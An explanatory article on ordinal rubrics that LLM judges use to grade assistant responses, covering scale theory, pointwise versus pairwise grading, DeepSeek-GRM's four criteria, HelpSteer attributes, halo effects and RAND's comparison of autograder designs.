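# Ordinal Rubrics for Language Models That Grade Assistant Responses

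## What an ordinal rubric is and how a language model grades with one

An ordinal rubric is a scoring guide whose levels run in order from worse to better, such as "not useful", "useful" and "highly useful". Rubrics come from education, where teachers mark essays with them, and AI developers now use them to grade the answers of AI assistants. The grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A rubric names one or more criteria, each a single quality such as relevance. Each criterion has a set of levels, and a more detailed rubric adds a level description to each, a line or two on what a response must be like to earn that level. The levels have an order but no known spacing, so "highly useful" is better than "useful" by an unknown amount.

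Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most questions people ask an assistant have no single answer that a program could check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace human graders. The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to coding, and gathered about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a human expert chose the same winner in 85% of the comparisons where both picked one, compared with 81% for two humans. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 60% of the time when it scored each answer separately, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random voting would give 33%. GPT-4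 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but both rates were much higher when ties were excluded. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes LLM judging as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

### What the judge reads

A prompted judge gets all its instructions from the prompt, which usually contains the user's task, the response, the criteria, the levels and an output format. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reproduces a typical current prompt, which follows the MT-Bench procedure for grading a single answer. The prompt first tells the model to act as a strict, expert judge. It then gives the conversation, the answer, one criterion and a scale from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The judge must consider only that criterion, give its reasoning before the score, and reserve a 10 for an answer without even a minor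 flaw. In a two-turn conversation, the judge grades only the last answer, but an answer that ignores a constraint from the first turn counts as poor. The judge must give the score as an integer in a labelled field, so a program can collect thousands of scores without anyone reading the explanations.

Other developers fill the same frame more fully or more thinly. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* adds step-by-step instructions and graded examples, one of them a nonsense sentence about purple monkeys and a submarine that earns a 1. The prompt in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of judges working in many languages, has almost nothing in it: an integer from 1 to 5, no explanation allowed, and no account of what a 3 looks like. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a documentation page for Amazon's Bedrock service, gives a judge prompt for logical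 cohesion with five described levels. In paraphrase:

- Not at all: the reasoning has too many errors, contradictions or large gaps.
- Not generally: some of it hangs together, but errors spoil it.
- Neutral/Mixed: the judge cannot tell whether the reasoning is correct.
- Generally yes: the main point stands despite small slips.
- Yes: the reasoning is sound throughout.

The middle level is odd because it describes the judge's uncertainty, while the levels on either side describe the response. It is not obvious that uncertainty belongs halfway between bad and good reasoning.

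### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

The word "ordinal" comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. His 1946 paper, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded to a British committee that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether anyone can measure human sensation. Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules. He then sorted scales by how much their numerals mean, which he judged by what changes to the numerals leave the scale as useful as before.

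On a nominal scale, numerals are only names, like the numbers that identify football players in Stevens's example. Swapping two players' numbers would identify them just as well. An ordinal scale adds rank. On the scale of mineral hardness, a higher number means a harder mineral, and any relabelling that keeps the order works, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 4, 9. An interval scale adds equal steps. The change from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade equals the change from 20 to 30, and the two changes remain equal in Fahrenheit because the conversion only multiplies by one constant and adds another (x′ = ax + b). But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero point is a convention. Saying that one quantity is twice another requires Stevens's fourth type, the ratio scale, which includes the scales for length and weight.

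A rubric's levels are ordinal: they have an order, but without further evidence we can't assume that the steps between them are equal. Amazon's five labels could be numbered 1 to 5, or 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the descriptions would fit equally well. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, but he admitted that researchers who compute them often get useful results. Critics have disputed his typology of scales ever since, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

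One rubric can mix ordinal, binary and nominal criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria. Satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity are ordinal, and factual accuracy is binary. Response length is nominal because an answer can be too brief or too wordy, and neither fault ranks above the other.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

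In pointwise grading, the judge scores each response by itself. In pairwise grading, it sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. An ordinal rubric suits pointwise grading because its level descriptions apply to one response at a time.

Pointwise grading also needs far fewer judgments when there are many models. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments per question, which is 4,950 for 100 models, against 100 pointwise scores. *SCAN* (2025) rejects pairwise comparison for this reason, though it acknowledges that pairwise results are usually more reliable. The usual explanation is that a judge that sees both answers can notice a small difference that separate scores would miss. Zheng and colleagues add that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

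The advantage seems to depend on the judge, though. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how often judges pick the response that human annotators preferred. With the best settings for each method, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on the RewardBench test set when it compared pairs and 88.0% when it scored responses singly. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, did better on MT-Bench with single scores (81.6%) than with pairs (75.4%). The same experiments included a hybrid in which the judge sees both responses in one prompt and scores each. This largely closed the gap for the smaller models, perhaps because writing two scores works as a step of reasoning before the verdict.

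Comparing two answers also introduces errors that scoring each one alone avoids. The order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Style can also change the verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges, four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases under pairwise grading and 9% under pointwise grading. This is good evidence that these changes in style affect pointwise scores less, but it does not show that pointwise scores are more accurate, because the experiment did not check whether the first verdicts were right.

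Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well. Depending on the judge, pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and pairwise verdicts in 2% to 7%. A tie was the correct result, so pointwise scoring was right far more often on these pairs, but its tendency to produce ties is a drawback when two responses differ in quality.

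### From one number to separate criteria

Two influential scoring prompts of 2023 did not describe the levels of their scales. The research group LMSYS wrote one of them to compare its chatbot Vicuna, released that March, with rival chatbots. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) lists the qualities GPT-4 was to rate, which were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints the prompt, in which GPT-4 is shown two answers together and told to give each assistant an overall score from 1 to 10, then explain the scores. Over 80 questions, Vicuna received 638 points and ChatGPT 693. That ratio of 92% was the basis for the well-known claim of "90%* ChatGPT Quality", where the asterisk referred to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The caution was justified, since when ChatGPT judged the same two chatbots,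 swapping the order of the answers produced conflicting results on 66 of the 80 questions.

The MT-Bench prompt, published that June, shows the judge one answer at a time and moves the explanation ahead of the score. GPT-4 had to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and then rate the response from 1 to 10, but the prompt didn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7. A model's result is the average of 160 ratings, two for each question. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, Vicuna-13B 6.39, and LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, 2.61. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that the single score combines several qualities and suggested that later work separate them.

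A single overall score of this kind is called holistic. Its weakness is that two graders can disagree without either making a mistake. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) illustrates this with two answers on how to get the smell out of gym shoes. One reader prefers the answer with more ideas, and another prefers the answer that gets to the point. *HELM Instruct* therefore scores each response separately on five criteria, including completeness and conciseness. Level descriptions were also in use by then. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reproduces the template of Prometheus, an open judge model. The template has a slot for a written score rubric and an instruction to grade from 1 to 5 by that rubric and not "in general".

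Educators call a rubric with separate scores analytic. Rao and Callison-Burch give three reasons to prefer it. Separate scoring reduces the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the grade on another. It lets a developer find out which particular criteria a judge grades unreliably. And it tells whoever is improving the assistant what to work on. Their software goes as far as making a separate call to the judge for every criterion, so three judges and six criteria mean 18 calls per response. To get back to one number, it gives each level a value v between 0 and 1 and each criterion a weight w, and, where all the weights are positive, computes

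score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Somebody has to choose those values, and the choice supplies the spacing that an ordinal scale lacks.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) take the division a step further in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. What they call atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides only whether a response does something, not how well it does it.

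None of these has become standard practice. The DeepSeek-GRM paper of April 2025, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, includes ordered verbal levels for qualities such as usefulness and relevance. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) still lists four qualities and requires one overall number, as Vicuna's did. Unlike Vicuna's, it shows the judge a single response, uses a scale from 0 to 100 and allows no explanation.

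### One rubric for every prompt, or one for each

CHARM-100 applies the same six criteria to every conversation. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a different approach in ResearcherBench, a test of AI systems that search and summarise scientific literature. Experienced researchers wrote a separate list of yes-or-no criteria for each of the test's 65 questions. The lists contain 931 criteria in all, about 14 per question, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

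A list written for one question can check whether the answer contains a particular fact, which no shared rubric can do. However, every new prompt takes expert time, and scores are harder to compare because 60% on one question and 60% on another refer to different lists. The effort is most worthwhile when many responses answer the same prompt. RiceChem, a collection of graded chemistry exams, covers 1,240 student answers with only 27 criteria because all the students answered the same four questions. Different people rarely give an assistant the same prompt, which is a large part of the case for shared criteria such as usefulness and relevance, though their level descriptions then have to be general enough to fit both a poem and an answer about tax.

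### What the scores are for

The oldest use is to compare models. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research assistants on ResearcherBench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Google's system came first at 0.692, followed by OpenAI's at 0.620 and xAI's at 0.579. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the order was the same, but the gap between the top two was no longer statistically significant.

Developers also use judges to choose training data. They have the judge pick the better of two responses and train a model on these preferences, or they keep only the responses the judge rates as good and use them as examples to imitate. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judgments are central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scores matter more where an application needs an absolute grade, as in marking students' work or rewarding a model. A third use is best-of-N selection, in which the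 assistant writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If answers tie for the top score, the choice between them is left to chance.

The most consequential use of these grades is probably as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, something scores them, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The conventional scorer is a scalar reward model, trained on human preferences to turn a conversation into a single continuous number. It receives no rubric, as *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* points out, so nobody can read its criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks whose answers are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced such models with training data that includes rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges responses. The judge is the same network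 as the model being trained, and DeepSeek trains its answering and judging together. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with robust scoring and a much smaller need for human annotation. Using the same network for both also means that a blind spot in the model's answers may reappear in the grades it gives them.

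## Instruction following, usefulness, detail and relevance as criteria

DeepSeek had already published the full prompt of an earlier generative reward model in April 2025. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that they trained from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. The rubric in its prompt has four criteria with four levels each, and every level carries a band of points. In paraphrase:

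| Points | Instruction adherence | Usefulness | Level of detail | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Follows every instruction | Thorough and accurate, and deals with the whole problem | Plenty of detail on every side of the question | Stays close to the topic |
| 6–8 | Follows most, with omissions or misunderstandings | Helps in part, but is short on detail or accuracy | Fairly detailed, but important details are missing | On topic, with some unneeded material |
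| 3–5 | Follows some, but misses the main requirements | Offers little, and most of it is wrong or beside the point | Some detail, but not thorough | Much of it strays from the topic |
| 1–2 | Follows none | Wholly wrong or beside the point | Very short, without the details it needs | Entirely off topic |

Each criterion also has one example. A response with factual errors but the right general direction is "Useful but Incomplete", the second-highest level, and a conclusion without an explanation is "Not Detailed", the lowest. A response that gives one example when the user required three is "Partially Adhered", which seems generous.

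Each criterion has its own points, but the judge gives each response only one overall score, an integer from 1 to 10. Before scoring, it names further criteria that suit the query, gives each a weight, and writes an analysis comparing the responses. No formula connects the score to the four criteria. The only guidance in the prompt is that 1 means a response does not meet the criteria at all, 6 means it meets some parts, and 10 means it meets them perfectly.

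Liu and colleagues describe the four criteria as example principles that guide the judge, and a transcript in the paper shows that the judge can use them loosely. A student had asked for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors. The judge gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the core material, and 20% each to clarity and engagement. It used none of the four general criteria by name. A developer who sees a 7 from this judge therefore can't tell from the score alone which quality lowered it.

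Better criteria improve accuracy, at least for a weaker judge. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave off-the-shelf judges difficult chat comparisons from RewardBench. Gemma-2-27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 68.0% with criteria that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had filtered. GPT-4o improved only from 76.1% to 77.8% with the filtered criteria. The researchers kept criteria that had led to correct scores, so a developer grading new responses could not filter the same way without already knowing the right answers.

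DeepSeek also uses other sets of criteria. For training on single responses, the same appendix has a rubric whose criteria are instruction adherence, clarity and accuracy, with a score of 0 or 1.

### What each criterion measures

Instruction following means meeting the explicit requests in the prompt, including any limits on length, format or language. A grader could list those requests and check them one by one. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) divides them into two kinds, the goal of the task and restrictions such as a style, a format or a required method. Its dataset, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's grades for 255,864 responses from 17 models.

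Usefulness measures whether the user ends up with what they needed. It is the broadest of the four criteria, because a response usually has to be correct, reasonably complete and on topic to help anyone.

Level of detail measures how much of the information the question calls for is in the response, while relevance measures how much of the information in the response is called for by the question. They correspond to recall (the share of needed items that a search finds) and precision (the share of found items that are needed) in search engines. A one-word answer can be perfectly relevant but lack detail, and an encyclopedia article can be very detailed but answer a different question.

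In search, though, "relevance" has a wider meaning. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) splits it into exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit. It found that topicality (roughly, being on the right subject) was necessary for a relevant result but not sufficient. DeepSeek's relevance levels deal almost entirely with topicality, while coverage falls under usefulness and detail. A developer who applies one field's definition of "relevance" in the other will be grading something different.

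DeepSeek's level texts overlap, even though the definitions above separate the criteria. The usefulness levels mention accuracy, missing details and irrelevant content. A response that strays from the topic can therefore lose points under both relevance and usefulness. A response that omits a detail can lose points under detail and usefulness, and also under instruction following if the user asked for that detail. Usefulness is the only obvious criterion for penalizing a factual error, because the level texts for the other criteria don't mention accuracy.

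A rubric can reasonably count a serious fault more heavily, but here the extra weight depends on how the criteria's descriptions happen to overlap, so an omission may lower the score more than an error. When the judge reports a single integer, readers can't see how many times it counted the same fault. A stricter rubric could limit usefulness to whether the information is correct and the user can act on it, and leave omissions and digressions to the other criteria.

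### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks for the capitals of the five Nordic countries as a comma-separated list, and the assistant gives all five correctly as bullet points. Instruction following falls to 6–8 and the other three criteria stay at the top, which seems right if a person will read the answer. If a program will read it, the bullet points may make it unusable, and usefulness then drops sharply too. The grader may not be able to tell from the prompt whether the reader is a person or a program. UltraFeedback's instruction-following scale is harsher on this response, giving 3 out of 5 to one that meets the goal but neglects the restrictions.

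A response can also follow every instruction and still be useless. If a user asks for three tips on sleeping better, each under ten words, an assistant might suggest sleeping earlier, longer and more deeply. That response deserves 10 for both instruction following and relevance, but perhaps 3 for usefulness and 2 for detail. The plain average is 6.25, in the same band as a decent answer with gaps, although the user has learned nothing. This case is the best reason to grade instruction following and usefulness separately, but it also shows that combining the scores can hide a useless response.

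Refusals are harder to grade because the rubric has no rule for them. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email and the assistant declines, a literal grader would have to give 1 or 2 for both instruction following and usefulness. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains judges to reason at length before choosing between two responses, avoids this with a prompt adapted from RewardBench. The prompt tells the judge to consider safety first when a request is harmful, and otherwise to consider first how precisely the response carries out the instruction. DeepSeek-GRM can add safety as a separate criterion, and it picked the better response in 88.0% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, so it evidently does not apply the four criteria literally. A developer who copies only the four criteria and fixes the output to four scores would lose that flexibility.

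Some refusals are admissions of ignorance. In one of the transcripts from Liu and colleagues, a user complains that an assistant's real-time cryptocurrency prices are wrong. One response admits that it has no live data and explains how to find the prices. The other apologises and lists new ones. DeepSeek-GRM scored them 7 and 5 respectively, but the benchmark labels the second response as better, and the researchers classed the verdict as a failure because the judge cannot check live prices. The judge's analysis credited the second response with accurate prices but still ranked it lower. Whether the honest response deserved to lose depends on whether those prices were true, which no grader can establish from the text. UltraFeedback has a separate aspect for honesty, under which a model should recognise the limits of its knowledge and express uncertainty, so the admission would earn credit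 there.

The last case is a long answer to a question that needs one line. A user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. One assistant replies "Yes", and another adds four paragraphs on the city's history. Both follow the instruction and answer the question, so suppose each gets 10 for instruction following and 10 for usefulness. The long reply gets 10 for detail and perhaps 7 for relevance. The short reply gets 10 for relevance, but DeepSeek's example of a "Not Detailed" response is a bare conclusion, so it gets at most 2 for detail. With equal weights, the long reply averages 9.25 and the short one averages 8 at most. The lowest level is for responses that lack necessary details, and this question needs none, so a careful judge could still give the short reply a higher detail score despite the example.

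### One response on all four criteria

An invented response shows how the overlaps work in an ordinary case. The user asks for three vegetarian dinners that take under half an hour, in one sentence each. The assistant suggests simmering tinned chickpeas in coconut milk and curry paste for 20 minutes, folding spinach and feta into an omelette, and frying noodles with mushrooms and oyster sauce. It then adds a sentence about the growing popularity of vegetarian restaurants. Oyster sauce normally contains oysters. A reasonable grader might give these scores:

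| Criterion | Level | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Partially Adhered | 7 | One dish is not vegetarian, and there is an extra sentence |
| Usefulness | Useful but Incomplete | 7 | Two dishes work, but the third rests on a factual error |
| Level of detail | Detailed but Slightly Lacking | 8 | The methods are clear, but there are no quantities |
| Relevance | Generally Relevant | 8 | The last sentence does not help anyone cook dinner |

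The oyster sauce and the remark about restaurants each lower two scores. Changing "oyster" to "soy" would probably raise instruction following to 8 and usefulness to 9. The score for detail is the most doubtful, because the judge takes off points for missing quantities when the user asked for one sentence per dish. Including quantities would have made those sentences long and clumsy, so another grader could fairly give a 9. DeepSeek's format reduces all of this to a single 7 or 8.

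### Detail as a merit, a description or a fit

DeepSeek's scale for detail has no level for too much detail. Excess detail lowers a response's score only when it is off topic, and then only on the relevance criterion. But detail that is on topic can still make a response worse, because it takes time to read, can bury the answer, and adds statements that could be wrong. A beginner may also need less detail than an expert. When developers use the scores as a training reward, a criterion that rises with detail encourages the model to write at length whatever the question.

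NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset treats length differently. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, had about 200 annotators in the United States rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and kept 37,120 rated responses. Three of the attributes are merits:

- Helpfulness is how well the response matches what the user was looking for.
- Correctness means that the response contains no errors or invented facts and also covers everything the instruction requires.
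- Coherence means that the response is clear, consistent with itself and free of repetition.

The other two criteria, complexity and verbosity, describe a response without measuring its quality. Complexity runs from language a child can follow (0) to writing that requires expertise (4). Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer (0), through an average length for what the prompt asks (2), to a lengthy or wordy one (4). A response can score 4 on verbosity because it is detailed or because it repeats itself.

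Verbosity is relative to the question, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. In the guidelines' example of a yes-or-no question, a plain "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. The verbosity rating is not a judgment of quality, and the annotator records under helpfulness whether the response served the user.

Another example in the guidelines is a request for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light. One response copies the paragraph's first sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence because the copied sentence is perfectly clear. Two good summaries get 4 on all three of these criteria and 2 for verbosity. One has a complexity of 3 and the other 2, but their other ratings are the same.

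Across the dataset, helpfulness had a strong Pearson correlation with correctness (0.85) and coherence (0.63), and a weak one with verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24). A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings rise together in a perfectly straight line. Longer responses therefore seem to have been slightly more helpful on average, but if the best length is somewhere in the middle, a straight-line measure will understate how much length matters. The average verbosity was also only 1.53, below the level for an average length, so many of these responses were fairly short and could have been longer without becoming too long. The same correlation may not hold for an assistant that already writes too much.

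Wang and colleagues also report that the four other attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points. One reason is probably that correctness is defined broadly. It includes covering everything the user required, and a completely irrelevant response scores 0. HelpSteer's criteria therefore overlap much as those in DeepSeek's rubric do, except that correctness is the broad criterion that includes the others.

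Describing length without judging it lets whoever uses the data decide what length to prefer. The NVIDIA team trained a model to write at a requested level of each attribute, and raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. For its main benchmark results, however, the team requested a 4 on all five HelpSteer attributes, including verbosity, which in practice treated verbosity as a merit. The model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench with responses averaging 1,193 characters. Llama 2 Chat averaged 1,351 characters and scored 6.86, so longer responses did not always score higher.

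A rubric can also grade how well the response fits the request. Under the RewardBench prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model*, a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for, and the judge should consider whether its length suits the instruction. The best amount of detail is then in the middle of the scale, as with response length in CHARM-100, Rao and Callison-Burch's test set. Developers don't seem to have settled on one view. *Reward Reasoning Model* also reproduces DeepSeek's four criteria, without the points, for use with GPT-4o on another benchmark, so the same paper contains one prompt that rewards detail and one that penalises any excess.

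For a general assistant, fit seems the best of the three because it is what the user cares about. But the judge has to work out how much detail the user wanted, and judges do not always do this well. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 graded four responses using a prompt that covered only instruction following, but detail still affected the scores. It gave a short reply 3 out of 5 for lacking detail, a fuller one 4 because it could have said more, and the two longest replies 5. The user had not asked for more detail, yet the researchers present this as accurate grading.

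### Scoring the criteria together or separately

A developer with four criteria can ask the judge for one overall number, as DeepSeek does. The developer can also ask for all four scores in one answer, or make a separate call for each score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares these last two methods, which it calls whole-rubric and per-criterion judging. Its main experiments use separate calls because of the halo effect, which psychologists have documented in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920.

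One of DeepSeek's transcripts appears to show a halo effect. The two programs being compared were JavaScript functions for a number sequence, nearly identical, but one had a stray term in a formula. In this run the judge wrote out a score for each criterion, though the prompt had not required it. The correct program got 10 for instruction following, 10 for usefulness, 9 for detail and 10 for relevance. The faulty one got 8, 6, 8 and 8. The error justifies lower scores for instruction following and usefulness, but it is hard to see how it makes the program less detailed or less relevant. In another run on the same programs, the judge marked both as wrong and gave them identical scores.

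One transcript can't show how common this is, and a correlation between criteria doesn't prove a halo either, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) addresses the second problem by first accounting for each response's general quality. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. A statistical model then predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge (its general tendency to score low) and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge's residuals are high on several competencies for the same essays, its scores reflect a shared impression that the essays' general quality does not explain. The measure of halo is the average correlation between residuals across the ten pairs of competencies.

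When a single call scored every competency, the scores shared a general impression of the essay, known as a halo. Using a separate call for each competency halved this effect. It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges' halo was at or above the range of trained human raters, but a check in which judges and humans scored the same essays on the same scales found no credible excess. The test of separate calls was an exploratory addition to the original plan and used student essays rather than assistant responses, so the size of the improvement may differ elsewhere.

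*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from scores for four qualities of a summary. It treats a grader's scores on two criteria as if they came from two people and measures their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. High agreement means that the grader is barely telling the two criteria apart. Two LLM judges separated the criteria about as sharply as human experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. However, the pairs with high agreement differed between the judges and the experts. A judge can therefore show a normal amount of correlation between criteria overall and still confuse two that an expert would keep apart.

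Reducing halo is worthwhile only if the separate scores are better for some purpose, and the results on this conflict. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's four aspect scores and another on its single overall score. On four sets of human preferences, the first picked the preferred response 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. About three-quarters of that small gap came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the results were 65.2% and 62.0%. GPT-4 had also seen four responses side by side when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave the overall score, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference.

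The most direct comparison comes from the research organisation RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of setting up a judge:

- Single rubric: one call, with the task, the scale and a description of each score in one prompt.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric to make it more structured, and the judge uses the new version.
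- List of items: the judge checks each required element in a separate call and answers yes or no, and the score is the sum.
- Criteria decomposition: a model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria. An algorithm chooses the weights that give the smallest error on 85 synthetic examples.
- Prompt optimisation: software called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce the error on synthetic examples.

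Five models served as judges, and experts had already graded all the material. It consisted of 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers about specialised biology (BioTAQ) and a set of attempts by AI agents to order DNA online (TwistDNA). The measure was the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', rescaled so that different scales are comparable. Lower is better. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the errors were:

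| Design | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Decomposition had a larger error than the single rubric for all five judges on both benchmarks where RAND tried it, by 0.002 to 0.044 on the essays and by 0.091 to 0.254 on HarmBench. Checking items one at a time reduced the error of the three smaller models on the biology questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for instance, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The two larger models did slightly worse that way, as did all five on TwistDNA. Most of the differences on the biology questions are within the margin of error because there were only 48 answers.

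Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline result is that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to two weaker judges, the older open model Prometheus on HarmBench and the small GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. That range is not its advantage over the more complex designs. Decomposition also beat Prometheus, by 11 to 17 points, with four of the five models. With GPT-4.1, the single rubric did at least as well as three non-expert people. Its error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology questions, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

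The RAND result is less decisive for a rubric like DeepSeek's than it looks. Both tests of decomposition used a single overall grade as the target, which the judge had to rebuild from separate criterion scores. Badly chosen weights would raise the error even if every criterion score were right. HarmBench is particularly poorly suited to decomposition because its human graders made a yes-or-no decision about each response, which RAND divided into three criteria with three sub-criteria each. Neither test compared the judge's score on a criterion with a human score on the same criterion. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, without extended reasoning.

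Splitting relevance into separate criteria has worked well in search. The method in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* grades four parts of relevance individually and then combines the grades into one label. In a 2024 competition for LLM judges, it ranked search systems almost exactly as human grades did, with the highest rank correlation of any entry (0.99). It was more lenient than the human graders, but equally so towards every system, so the ranking did not suffer. RAND's measure would have counted that leniency as error. The two findings are therefore compatible, because separate criteria can rank systems correctly and still miss the exact grades.

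In RAND's tests, one prompt containing all the criteria was at least as accurate as a separate call for each criterion. It is also cheaper, so a developer who needs only an overall grade has little reason to pay for separate calls. Separate scores are useful when someone will act on them, for example when a developer needs to know whether a new version of an assistant has become less relevant or only less detailed. In that case it makes sense to grade each criterion in its own call, which takes four times as many calls, and to compare a sample of the scores with human grades on the same criteria.

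## How the levels of a criterion are described

However a developer arranges the calls, the judge eventually has to place a response at one level of a criterion, and the level descriptions are its main guide. A good set of descriptions passes four tests:

- Every possible response fits some level, or there is a rule for what to do with it.
- No response fits two levels.
- The levels follow one order, so a response moves down the scale for the same kind of reason at every step.
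- The descriptions name things that a judge can observe in the prompt and the response.

If a response fits no level, or fits two, the levels don't settle which score to give, and two judges may choose differently. The same problem arises when a scale mixes two qualities and a response is strong on one and weak on the other. Levels also need to describe things a judge can observe, such as the number of items in a list, and not whether the user was satisfied. Amazon's scale for logical cohesion fails on this point because its middle level records the judge's own doubt instead of a feature of the response.

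### DeepSeek's levels under these tests

In DeepSeek-GRM's prompt, the second-highest level for instruction following is for responses that follow most instructions, and the level below it is for responses that follow some but miss the main requirements. The first description depends on how many instructions the response follows, while the second also depends on which ones. As a result, a response that follows most instructions but misses the main requirements could fit both levels, and one that follows only some instructions but meets the main requirements fits neither.

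Suppose a user wants a cover letter under 200 words, in British spelling, without the word "passionate", and signed "Sam". One assistant writes a sensible letter signed "Sam", but it runs to 350 words, uses American spelling and includes "passionate". This response meets the main requirement but follows only two of the five instructions, so it fits neither the level for following most instructions nor the level for missing the main requirement. Another assistant writes a short poem that obeys all four restrictions. The poem fits both levels, because it follows four of the five instructions but isn't a cover letter.

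The example that accompanies these levels adds to the confusion. In it, a response that gives one example where the user required three receives the level for following most instructions, although one out of three is not most. That level would make sense if the response also followed several other instructions, but none are mentioned. A judge that relies on the example will therefore be more lenient than one that relies on the description.

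The prompt's general note on scores also fits badly with the levels. In the note, a 6 means that a response meets some parts of the criteria. On the instruction-following scale, a response that meets some instructions gets 3–5, and the band for meeting most instructions starts at 6. The note covers the overall score and the bands cover single criteria, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if a response falls in the 3–5 band on every criterion, the judge could justify an overall score of either 4 or 6.

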